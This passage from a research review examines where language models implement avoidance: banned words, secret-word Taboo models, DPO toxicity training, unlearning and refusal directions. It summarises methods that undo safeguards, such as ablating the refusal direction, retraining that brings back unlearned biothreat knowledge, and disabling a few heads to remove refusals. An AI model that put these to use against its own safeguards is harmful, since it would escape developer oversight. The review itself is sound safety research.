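All three studies are consistent with the idea that telling a model not to say a word both introduces the word and works against it. Their findings differ more on where this happens. Mann and colleagues found only small effects in the late layers, where Rana found that successes and failures diverge. One possible reason is that disabling a head also removes its indirect effects, which direct logit attribution ignores. Middle layers could then set up the suppression that late layers carry out. The studies also used different models, and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

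Some independent evidence suggests that the middle layers matter. Ramnauth and Scassellati found heads in layers 8 to 15 that attended more to the concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt asked for it. For negated answers, *How Language Models Process Negation* found that direct suppression was most common at layer 14. But a head can attend to a word without amplifying it, and Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational. The finding of 15 to 20 amplifying heads still comes from one model and needs a replication that disables those heads together.

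Other work also finds that a forbidden concept remains detectable. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Most models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it, but still more strongly than other unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the older Claude 3 models, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer. A failure to suppress a thought may also be detectable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a refinement of the logit lens and reports that "damn" surfaced inside a model when it failed to suppress a thought as instructed.

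### Models that keep a word secret

In all these experiments, the prompt contains the forbidden word or a description of it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided that complication in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* by training versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the prompt or the training data, so each model had to infer it from example hints.

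While one model gave hints about "smile" without ever writing the word, the logit lens showed a clear peak for it around layers 30 to 37. But across 20 secret words, the lens's top candidate at layer 32 was correct for only 16.5% of answers, and the correct word was among the top five for 35%. Another language model, given only the hints, identified the secret word 54.5% of the time.

Even this may overstate how visible the word is. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. They found that the narrower training in an earlier draft, which left this chat out, had made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from the activations. The first Taboo models had similarly narrow training. When the researchers asked the new Taboo models for the word directly, neither the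 internal methods nor clever prompting worked well. They attribute this to the model being able to decline to answer without ever retrieving the word. In that case, no component has a raised logit to suppress, and knowing the word does not help a researcher look for such a component.

The two studies did find one sign of suppression of a specific token. Training seems to have strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language, with the start of the answer already written, worked notably better. But both studies aimed to recover the word, and neither looked for the components that suppress it.

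### A band of layers, not a circuit

Having a specific forbidden word to track helps. It let Rana measure how well each ban worked, follow the word through the layers and narrow the divergence to six of the 28 layers, or perhaps the last two. In Llama-2, it led to a list of 35 components that reproduce the suppression. But neither study traced how the instruction reaches those components and changes what they do, which is necessary to identify a circuit.

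The mechanism may still be confined to a few components. Rana's interventions were too coarse to find a small set of heads, and the Llama-2 heads were hard to explain even after the researchers had found them. A fair test of whether avoidance causes the difficulty would apply the same methods to the opposite instruction. The researcher could tell Qwen to use a particular unlikely word, choose prompts on which it obeys about as often as it obeys the ban, and see whether the search can locate anything smaller than a band of layers.

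## Does training against toxicity remove the capability or route around it?

Banning a word in a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model can still write the word in other contexts. Training a model to be less toxic does change its weights. This might remove the model's ability to write insults, or it might route around that ability, leaving it in the weights but changing when the model uses it. If training altered the parts that produce insults, a researcher could find the change by comparing those parts before and after training. If training routed around them, those parts will look the same, and the researcher has to find what now keeps them inactive.

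### What it means for a capability to remain

The claim that a capability remains after training can mean three different things:

- The weights that promote the unwanted output are unchanged.
- The content is still decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the model's activations.
- The unwanted behaviour returns after a small change to the model.

Any of these can be true without the others. A model that never writes insults may still need to recognise them, so a classifier might detect toxicity in its activations even if the model could not produce any. Unchanged weights may do nothing if training altered the earlier layers that supply their input. And if a behaviour returns after some retraining, the model may have learned it afresh. To rule this out, researchers need a control, such as a model that never had the capability.

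### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic text, then checked what happened to them when they trained the model to be less toxic. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. A layer's MLP output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP output = sum over neurons i of mᵢ × vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

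Here x is the residual stream and f is the activation function. The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the neuron then adds the value vector vᵢ to the stream. Multiplying a value vector by each token's unembedding vector, as in direct logit attribution, shows which words the neuron promotes.

The search had three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, using the residual stream in the last layer. It was right for 94% of the comments they had held back for testing. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream that stands for toxicity.
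2. They collected the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in this direction. One promoted swear words, another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted sexual terms.
3. They checked that these vectors affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score from an automated classifier was 0.453. Subtracting one of the value vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

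Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of teaching a model which of two replies people prefer. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred continuation and a rejected one. DPO compares the probability p that the model now gives each continuation with the probability that the original model gave it:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p preferred / original p preferred) − log(p rejected / original p rejected)])

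Here σ is the same function as in Rana's curve, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO therefore does not specify whether the model should suppress toxic text or promote harmless text.

The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. The researchers used the same probe for the steering, so the training targeted roughly the kind of toxicity that the probe detects. After DPO, the toxicity score was 0.208.

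Training hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Lee and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was above 0.99 for every weight vector, which is good evidence that training did not erase the toxic ones. But the weights that make the trained model less toxic also changed this little, so comparing weights does not show where the avoidance comes from.

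The toxic neurons' activations had changed more than their weights. The neurons were less active on the same prompts because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, the stream shifted in a consistent direction, often out of the region where that vector's neuron activates.

To find the source of the shift, Lee and colleagues looked at how the value vectors in earlier layers had changed, but most had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives a small negative number where ReLU would give zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and training moves its value vector by −0.004 along the direction of the shift. The neuron then contributes (−0.05) × (−0.004) = +0.0002 to the shift. Each contribution is tiny, but 10,000 such neurons together contribute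 2.

So the shift comes largely from neurons that researchers would usually call inactive on these prompts. Attribution graphs include only active features, and a similar analysis that included only strongly active neurons could miss most of the shift.

Lee and colleagues also restored the trained model's toxicity to about its original level, so the capability remained in the weights and was recoverable.

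### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

On this account, a change spread across many weights works by keeping a few toxic neurons inactive. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether those neurons matter that much in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Lee, the first author of the original study, is also an author of this one.) They trained GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Then, in each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works by making these neurons less active, this should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

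Setting the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO values produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of a toxic neuron, which included only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens contained a toxic word. Each model had between 3 and 59 of these, and they accounted for 0.4% to 20% of the reduction.

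To find what accounted for the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote in the toxic direction after DPO:

change for neuron i = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · toxic direction

The value vectors were again almost unchanged, so nearly all of the change came from the activations, which had shifted slightly in neurons throughout the model. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, while the rest wrote more. These opposing effects partly cancelled, leaving an overall reduction.

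Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training into four groups. In two of the groups, the neurons' value vectors point away from toxicity.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | How the activation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises |
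| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises |

The neurons in the last row have vectors that point away from toxicity, but their activations are negative, so multiplying the two adds a little toxicity. Bringing the activations closer to zero reduces it. These neurons are the largest of the four groups in GPT-2 Medium, where 87% of all neurons have a negative average activation.

The researchers then set whole groups to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting drop in toxicity as a share of the drop from DPO itself, calculated from the researchers' reported scores.

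| Model | 256 toxic neurons | The first group in the table above | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 41% | 121% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 7% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 2% | 117% |

In Llama, the first group contains about 60,000 neurons, all of which point towards toxicity and became less active, yet it accounts for only 3% of DPO's effect. This is strong evidence against explaining that model's behaviour by a few toxic neurons. (In Mistral, the much larger group did worse than the 256 neurons, a reminder that the effects of separate neurons do not simply add up.)

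The four groups reproduce most or all of the reduction, but they hardly localise it. In Llama they contain roughly half of all MLP neurons, about 240,000. Yang and colleagues also selected only neurons that wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, leaving out the half that worked against the reduction. This is probably why the groups outperform DPO in two of the models. The finding that neurons pointing towards toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active also follows from the selection. If a neuron's value vector stays the same, only those changes can make it write less in the toxic direction.

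Across all neurons, the size of a neuron's shift had almost no correlation with how closely it was aligned with toxicity (0.001 to 0.004). Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. A very slight tendency to reduce toxicity could still add up over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it is little help in choosing which neurons to examine first.

An intervention that needs no information from the DPO-trained model can also reduce toxicity. It changes the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. In all four models, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did, though the generated text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well. Many tiny changes can therefore be enough, but this doesn't establish that DPO works the same way, because the intervention chose the neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction or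 its opposite, and DPO's shifts followed no such order.

The evidence supports much of Lee and colleagues' account. In all four models, DPO left the toxic vectors in place and spread its changes widely. Toxic neurons also matter most in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Lee and colleagues studied. But making these neurons less active does not explain most of the reduction in toxicity, so the avoidance is more spread out than their account suggested.

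Both studies measure toxicity along a single direction, which may be too simple. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 Medium into three directions, roughly for swear words, milder insults and sexual terms, and found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one and away from another. Which neurons count as toxic therefore depends partly on the kind of toxicity the researcher measures, which is one of several reasons toxicity is a poorly specified target.

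### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Lee and colleagues compared their result with an earlier one, in which training also left a capability in place but the change to the model was much more concentrated. The earlier result came from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who studied fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models and artificial tasks so they would know which capabilities each model had.

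In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding 1, and with a low learning rate (the size of each training step) this seems to be roughly what it did. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count "a", and a probe could still read the number of "a"s from its activations. They call this thin addition to an existing capability a wrapper.

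A second experiment is closer to toxicity training because the model had to stop producing a whole class of outputs. Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple children's stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists, using three methods at two learning rates. Afterwards, they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model whose original training data had no stories with twists.

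Four of the six fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so it is no surprise that twists quickly became common again. The other two had fallen to 12%, the same rate as the control, and make a fairer comparison.

| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

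Both models recovered faster than the control, which suggests that they had kept some of the capability. The experiment's percentages are probably imprecise. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The models' loss on stories with twists, a more sensitive measure, also suggests this capability remained, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes also showed that fine-tuning had removed little information about twists, although it removed somewhat more at the higher learning rate.

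Jain and colleagues found the small set of neurons in the counting task, where the fine-tuned model gives a definite answer. They tested the story models with probes and retraining, which can show that a capability remains but not which components keep the model from using it. Their work is good evidence that fine-tuning can leave capabilities in place, but it does not show that learned avoidance comes from a few removable neurons.

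### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

The evidence on larger models comes mainly from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular knowledge. A model that can no longer answer questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, points out that methods which change the weights are usually evaluated on the assumption that the model's answers are a sufficient measure of what it still knows. Methods that intervene while the model is running may suppress the answer but leave the underlying representation intact.

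In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. Testing them on the same facts would not have shown whether unlearning had removed those facts, because the models could have learned them again. For facts learned in pretraining (a model's initial training on general text), retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Since the retraining did not supply the tested facts, most of them must still have been in the weights.

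O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report a similar result for circuit breaking, which tries to scramble a model's internal processing of a harmful subject so thoroughly that no simple classifier could read the information from its activations. They applied it to knowledge related to biological threats, then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The protection quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text could not have taught the models what they then appeared to know, so the knowledge must have survived circuit breaking in a recoverable form.

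These studies support the claim that training applied to a finished model often fails to remove capabilities, but they provide less evidence about how those capabilities survive. Recovering a fact shows that the weights still hold it in some form, but not that the components that once retrieved it are unchanged, or that a particular component is suppressing it. Only Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues identified toxic components in advance and checked that training had left them in place.

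### When the capability was never there

Researchers can also keep a capability from forming by removing the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all their data and some after filtering out documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

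The filtered models behaved very differently from those that had only been through circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biology text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues say this is not very much in absolute terms. The models lacked the facts but could still use them when a prompt supplied them.

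The claim that the capability remains does not hold for every model. A filtered model probably has nothing to suppress, and so no component that withholds an answer for a researcher to find. This makes filtered models a useful control for testing the claim.

Filtering training data works much less well for toxicity than for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against knowledge than against tendencies, because a detailed scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents and a filter can catch most of those, whereas a model can be insulting without any precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, and their tests of knowledge used mainly multiple-choice questions,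 but it is a good reason not to assume that results about forgotten facts also apply to toxicity.

In some cases, toxic training data makes toxicity easier to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-1B on the same clean text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They then tried to make the models less toxic with DPO on general preference data and with steering, which shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

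| | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| No further intervention | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| After DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| With weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic before any intervention, but it also made both interventions much more effective. Strong steering reduced toxicity further than weak steering, but it also did more harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The fairest evidence of a benefit is therefore weak steering of the model trained with toxic data, which gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model (19.82) and harmed text prediction less.

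Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts. In their toy model, which had more features than dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it. If the same happens in real models, steering a model away from toxicity disturbs fewer unrelated concepts. In Olmo-1B, adding toxic training data made probes on individual attention heads slightly more accurate on average at detecting toxicity, and more of the probes were especially accurate. The benefit shrank when toxic text made up more than about 10% of the training data. The study covers only one small model and one source of toxic text.

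A model may avoid toxicity better because it can represent toxicity clearly, so being able to decode toxicity from its activations is a poor sign that the training has failed. The steering result shows that intervening on 30 of the model's 384 heads can create avoidance, but DPO may not create it in the same heads.

### A change with no single location

In the example with 10,000 neurons, removing any one would reduce the shift by 0.01%, and removing a hundred would reduce it by only 1%. In the two-inhibitor case, by contrast, removing both components together reveals the cause. When the change is spread this widely, no short list of components accounts for much of the avoidance, so a better ablation method would not produce one.

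The lack of a specific token to trace cannot be the whole explanation either. Lee and colleagues also examined 295 prompts for which GPT-2 Medium's next word was one particular swear word. The logit lens showed that a few MLP layers did most to promote this word before DPO and promoted it much less afterwards. Even so, the cause was a small shift from many neurons in earlier layers. Toxicity training therefore gives the best evidence so far that avoidance may be hard to localise because its cause really is spread across the model.

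The changes may be small and widespread more because of the training method than because the behaviour is avoidance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference training's penalty on large departures from the original model, and Yang and colleagues suggest the same. Brief training at a low learning rate could have a similar effect. Copy-suppression head 10.7, which is unusually easy to find, formed during pretraining, when there was no earlier model to stay close to.

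If this explanation is right, a behaviour that DPO trains a model to produce should be just as hard to localise as one it trains the model to avoid. None of these studies tested this. A researcher could train one copy of a model to write more plot twists and another to write fewer, with the same DPO settings, and compare how many neurons account for each change. If the numbers were similar, the toxicity results would be evidence about preference training in general rather than avoidance.

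The change may also look simpler when described as a direction in the residual stream. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity probe's direction from the last layer of each original model, they achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with a slightly greater loss of language quality. This single direction reproduced much more of the effect than 256 neurons did. The result is encouraging for the study of refusal, where training may block capabilities without removing them. But the researchers chose the direction and how strongly to apply it, so the result shows one compact way to make a model less toxic and does not identify which weights account for DPO's effect.

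## Is refusal easier to localise than the argument predicts?

If avoidance is hard to localise only because it leaves no output to trace, refusal should be one of the easier cases, since most refusals open with recognisable words. If avoidance is inherently harder to localise, refusal should still be harder to localise than writing the dangerous answer it prevents. Researchers have studied refusal at levels ranging from a single direction in the residual stream to individual attention heads, and it looks much more compact at some levels than at others.

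### One direction in 13 models

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the residual stream, which they call the refusal direction. In tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "potentially harmful".

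The yoga refusal is the stronger evidence, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce a fluent refusal of a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues could count refusals by searching for stock phrases. That search can't show whether the rest of the reply makes sense, so they used a second model to check replies for harmful content.

The result does not show which components write the direction, because the researchers removed it at every layer and token position at once. Outputs commonly have a direction too. For example, "Paris" has its unembedding vector, and adding enough of that vector to the final residual stream would make almost any model write "Paris". At this level, then, refusal looks about as compact as a produced output.

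### Harmfulness and refusal

The model refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by looking at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

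They examined the residual stream at the last token of the request, and again at the last of the formatting tokens that separate the request from the reply. For each activation h, they calculated whether it was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

score = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly had positive scores at the end of the request, like other harmful requests. Their scores were negative after the formatting tokens, like those of other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly after the formatting tokens.

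Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions do different things. They took harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to something like "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction still gave "No". This second result is less informative, because "No" is both the correct answer and a natural way to begin a refusal.

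"Refusing harmful requests" includes at least two steps, and comparing a harmful request with a harmless one will identify components involved in either step. To isolate refusal, a researcher should compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it accepts. Choosing a suitable comparison is still difficult, even though refusals contain recognisable words.

### More than one refusal direction

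*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can all control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts, so if directions a and b lie in the cone, 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.9a + 0.1b do too. Two studies can therefore find different refusal directions in the same model and both be correct.

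Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals due to safety concerns, missing abilities and unclear requests. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. But steering along any of the directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. According to the paper, this is because all 11 kinds share a core set of features, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

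*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides more direct evidence about style. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova found one direction for harmful requests and another, about 75° away, for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". When they added a harmful-request direction on questions about the model, the model usually still refused, but it used words about danger and illegality 10.37 times per 100 tokens instead of 2.55. Adding a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16.

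The two directions also seem to depend on partly separate features. Disabling 250 features aligned with the first reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals about the model itself at 100%. Disabling 250 features aligned with the second reduced refusals about the model from 100% to 35% and barely affected refusals of harmful requests. These percentages are rough, since each comes from only 10 to 20 prompts. In the second case, many of the lost refusals became softer deflections rather than answers.

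The finding that a single direction controls refusal therefore partly holds up. Several directions can control refusal, but much of their effect seems to come through something they share.

### Which components write the direction?

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a refusal direction to the components that write it. In each of four models, they chose one direction at one layer, then looked for a subset of the earlier attention layers and MLPs that would reproduce the effect of intervening on the direction itself.

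| Model | Components in the subset | Share of earlier components | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

Siu and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode refusal diffusely. But a component here is a whole attention layer or a whole MLP with thousands of neurons, so a list of ten can still cover a lot of the model. The subsets are also not unique. In Qwen and Mistral, the components left out of the subset could still reproduce some of its effect by themselves, which suggests redundancy, whereas in Gemma and Phi they had almost no effect.

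Attention layers contributed most to separating harmful from harmless requests, while the MLPs' contributions were more spread out. Some MLPs wrote against the refusal direction. A researcher who kept only the components that promote refusal would miss those MLPs, just as a search that maximises the logit difference misses the negative name mover heads.

### A gate head that direct logit attribution misses

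Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, went down to individual heads in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The study used pairs of prompts, one on a sensitive topic and one closely matched control. To apply direct logit attribution, Frank had to choose tokens to represent refusing and complying. Refusal was straightforward, because a fixed set of words covers most openings. For compliance, the study used the first meaningful word of the model's reply to the control prompt:

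direction to trace = average unembedding vector of the refusal words − unembedding vector of the control reply's first word

In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Head 17.17 ranked only 149th of 1,152 on the first 24 pairs and 292nd on a sample of 120. Yet other tests suggest that this head helps start the process that the late heads continue.

One of these tests was a form of activation patching. Frank measured how much less likely the model found the control reply after the sensitive prompt than after the control prompt. Exchanging a single head's activations between the two prompts then gives two scores:

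- Necessity is the share of this gap that closes when the head receives its control activations on the sensitive prompt.
- Sufficiency is the share of the gap that opens up when the head receives its sensitive activations on the control prompt.

Head 17.17 scored 1.13% for necessity and 0.34% for sufficiency. Both effects are tiny but probably not noise. Frank multiplied the two scores and compared the result with 10,000 versions with the signs of the measurements flipped at random, and none was as large. However, the patching test covered only ten heads, so a more important head could be among the other 1,142.

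The head also affects later heads. When Frank knocked it out, five of the six later heads in the test contributed less to refusal, and the sixth contributed more. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out head 17.17 weakened the later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at a similar depth.

Frank calls head 17.17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers. The gate attends to the sensitive word in the prompt, while the amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens. Direct logit attribution ranks the gate low because the gate works mainly through other heads. It can miss the S-inhibition heads in the names task for the same reason, so this limitation applies to both avoidance behaviours and behaviours that produce an output.

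The other two models also have a candidate gate.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen result is weaker evidence about refusal than the word "gate" suggests. The prompts concerned topics that are politically sensitive in China, but Qwen refused only 9 of the 120, and eight of those refusals were about Tiananmen. So for most pairs, the gap must reflect some other difference in the model's replies.

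### One head or ten

The evidence from Phi-4-mini is better because Frank also tested what the model writes in response to requests it reliably refuses. The people who judged the replies did not know which intervention had produced each one.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
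| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing only the gate, or only a group of heads within one layer, made almost no difference. Changing ten heads across layers removed most refusals. No condition changed ten random heads, so general disruption may explain some of this effect. It probably doesn't explain all of the effect, because changing 26 heads had a smaller effect than changing those ten.

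Whether this counts as localised depends on what one expected. No single head controls refusal, but ten of Phi-4-mini's 768 heads, about 1.3%, are enough to disrupt it. That is a small number by the standards of this field, although identifying them does not explain how the model produces refusal.

The result did not hold in Gemma 2 2B. Intervening on several groups of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place, even though Gemma's gate had the highest necessity of the three. A head's effect on an internal score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on what the model writes.

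There is also some evidence that single heads matter less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. In every pair, the strongest effect of any single head was weaker in the larger model. This fits McDougall and colleagues' suggestion about larger models, though the forbidden-word results for Llama-2 suggest the opposite.

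### Refusing compared with generating harmful text

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing comparison between an avoidance behaviour and a produced output in the same model. It studies the weights behind refusal and the weights behind writing harmful answers.

To find the second set, they estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of a harmful response. They selected the weights with the largest effects, left out any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful responses, even when the researchers had stopped the model from refusing. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

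They then tested whether the selected weights in a short range of consecutive blocks had the same effect as the full set, where a block is one attention layer together with its MLP. A range succeeded if the harmfulness score of the model's replies came within 0.05 of the score for the full set. They decided in advance to count a behaviour as localised if a successful range covered no more than a quarter of the blocks.

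| Model | Blocks | Shortest range found for refusal | Shortest range found for harmful generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 (16%) | 16 (50%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 6 (12%) | None up to half the model |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 7 (11%) | None up to half the model |

Refusal met the criterion in all three models, while harmful generation met it in none. In Qwen2.5 14B, zeroing all the harmful-generation weights reduced the harmfulness score to 0.13, but zeroing only those in the best range covering half the blocks reduced it to 0.36. This is the opposite of what we would expect if avoidance behaviours were generally harder to localise.

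Orgad and colleagues' measure of success makes the finding more convincing. A range succeeded on refusal only if the model wrote a specific, relevant answer, which random damage would be unlikely to produce. For harmful generation, the answers only had to become less harmful, which damage could easily achieve, but short ranges failed even this easier test.

However, the two sets of weights came from different methods. The refusal weights came from an older method, which removes 2,600 times as many weights as the one Orgad and colleagues developed for refusal. A set that large may keep working without most of its layers because the remaining layers still contain so many of its weights. A better comparison would select both sets with the same method and match them for size.

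The comparison also measures only how many layers a behaviour covers. The harmful-generation weights are few but spread across many layers, while the refusal weights may be much more numerous but are effective within a few layers. Harmful generation could therefore look more compact than refusal if researchers counted weights, but less compact if they counted layers.

Harmful generation is also very broad. It includes malware, hate speech and instructions for causing physical harm, which share no characteristic wording. Refusal is avoidance, but it is narrow and repetitive. The result is good evidence against the idea that avoidance is always harder to localise, yet it fits the narrower idea that behaviours with a recognisable output are easier to localise. To separate these two ideas, researchers could compare refusal with an equally repetitive produced output, such as a standard greeting.

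### Disagreement about which layers matter

The refusal ranges that Orgad and colleagues found were between about a third and three quarters of the way through the models. By contrast, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, found that the MLP channels most relevant to refusal in the Llama and Gemma models they analysed were concentrated in the early layers and the final layer, with few in the middle.

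Kasliwal and colleagues' choice of comparison may explain much of this. They gave the model the same harmful request twice, once with the opening of a refusal and once with the opening of a compliant answer, so the two runs contained different words. Early layers have to process those words and late layers have to continue them, so both would probably stand out even if the decision to refuse took place in the middle layers. They also examined only MLPs, which leaves out the attention layers that Siu and colleagues found did most to separate harmful from harmless requests.

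The channels the researchers identified have some practical value. They trained models to refuse more harmful requests, changing either only those channels or the same type of weights without selecting channels. For crime-related requests in Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rates on harmful prompts were similar (83.6% with selection and 86.0% without), but the model refused only 2.6% of harmless prompts with selection, compared with 15.4% without. For sexual content, however, the same model refused more harmless prompts with selection (7.2%) than without (3.8%).

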